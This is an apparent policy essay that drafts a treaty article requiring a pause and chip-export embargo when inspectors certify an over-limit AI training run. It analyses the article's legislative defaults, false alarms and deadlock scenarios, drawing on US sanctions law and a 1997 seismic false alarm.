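1. When the inspectors certify that a training run above the limit is probably under way, the party on whose territory it is taking place shall pause it within 24 hours and report its size and purpose to all parties within five days.
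2. If that party does not pause the run, or if the state concerned is not a party, every other party shall suspend exports of AI chips to that state from the third day after the certificate.
3. Within 30 calendar days of the certificate, each party that has suspended exports shall hold a vote in its legislature on whether to continue. A party whose legislature votes against continuing may resume exports and does not breach this treaty by doing so.
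4. If a legislature holds no vote in that time, its party's suspension continues until the 120th day and then ends.
5. If the inspectors withdraw the certificate, all measures under this article end on the same day. The inspectors may not issue another certificate on the same evidence.
6. This article neither requires nor authorises the use of force.

The pause, the report and the first month of the embargo are automatic. Keeping the embargo after that is a reserved decision. The host country's legislature gets no vote on the pause, because the country has already promised to stay under the cap and a vote to resume would be a vote to break the treaty. As with any automatic trigger, every party would need an implementing law in force before it joined.

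Paragraph 4 has American precedents in which the law sets in advance what happens if Congress does not act. Under the U.S. Code, if the President finds that a country has passed on important design information for a nuclear bomb, sanctions take effect after 30 days unless Congress passes a law against them. The Code also lets the President make an exception to a ban on nuclear exports, but the exception takes effect only after 60 days of continuous session of Congress, and only if Congress has not enacted a law against it.

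### A false alarm

If violations are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, even with fairly good inspectors. Suppose inspectors watch 500 large data centres, of which 5 break the limit in a given year, and that they catch 90% of violators and wrongly suspect 2% of the other sites. They would then issue about 4.5 correct certificates and 9.9 mistaken ones, so roughly two in three would be false. This risk is the main reason to make the automatic part of the clause mild and easy to reverse.

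Suppose the inspectors certify a run in a party's territory on 1 March, and the government pauses it on 2 March. On 12 March the inspectors establish that the chips were running a finished model to answer customers' questions, and they withdraw the certificate. No embargo has begun and no legislature has met, but if the site has 100,000 chips that earn $2 an hour each, the ten-day pause has cost the owner $48 million. The owner would reasonably expect somebody to pay. A compensation fund would help, provided its cost did not make the inspectors afraid to report.

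The clause works less well when the alarm concerns a country that inspectors can't enter. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a tremor near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site, and some American officials suspected a secret test. The Central Intelligence Agency acknowledged only in early November, about eleven weeks later, that the event was not a nuclear test and had taken place under the sea, some 130 kilometres from the site. If an AI alarm took as long to resolve, legislatures would have to vote on day 30 without knowing whether it was correct, and an innocent country could spend eleven weeks under embargo. Drafters could require two independent kinds of evidence for such a certificate, but some real violations would then be missed.

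### A deadlocked legislature

Suppose the alarm is genuine, the state concerned is outside the treaty, and the leaders of a party's legislature can't agree to schedule a vote. Under paragraph 4, the embargo continues for another 90 days. Chip exporters can no longer end it by delaying the vote and would have to assemble a public majority against it. The clause also counts calendar days to prevent delay, because a period that pauses during recesses, like the one in the 1994 sanctions law, can last for months.

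The drawback is that legislators can avoid voting on a difficult question. Some would welcome that, and their right to decide would then be mainly formal. The 120-day limit puts some pressure on them, because the embargo lapses unless its supporters win a vote by then.

In the United States, the default also determines who can keep or end an embargo. Congress can end an embargo only by passing a law, which the President can veto. If the embargo continues by default, a President who supports it therefore needs the backing of just over a third of one chamber to keep it in force. If it lapses by default, either chamber can end it by not passing an extension, and the President can end it by refusing to sign one. Paragraph 3 would need a special American version because a simple vote in Congress against the embargo would have no legal effect.

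Neither default would stop the run that set off the alarm. The state concerned already has its chips, and if the run needs five more weeks, it will finish long before day 120. The embargo can only make the next run harder. Paragraph 1 could halt a nearly complete run, but only in a member state whose government is willing to switch off the machines.
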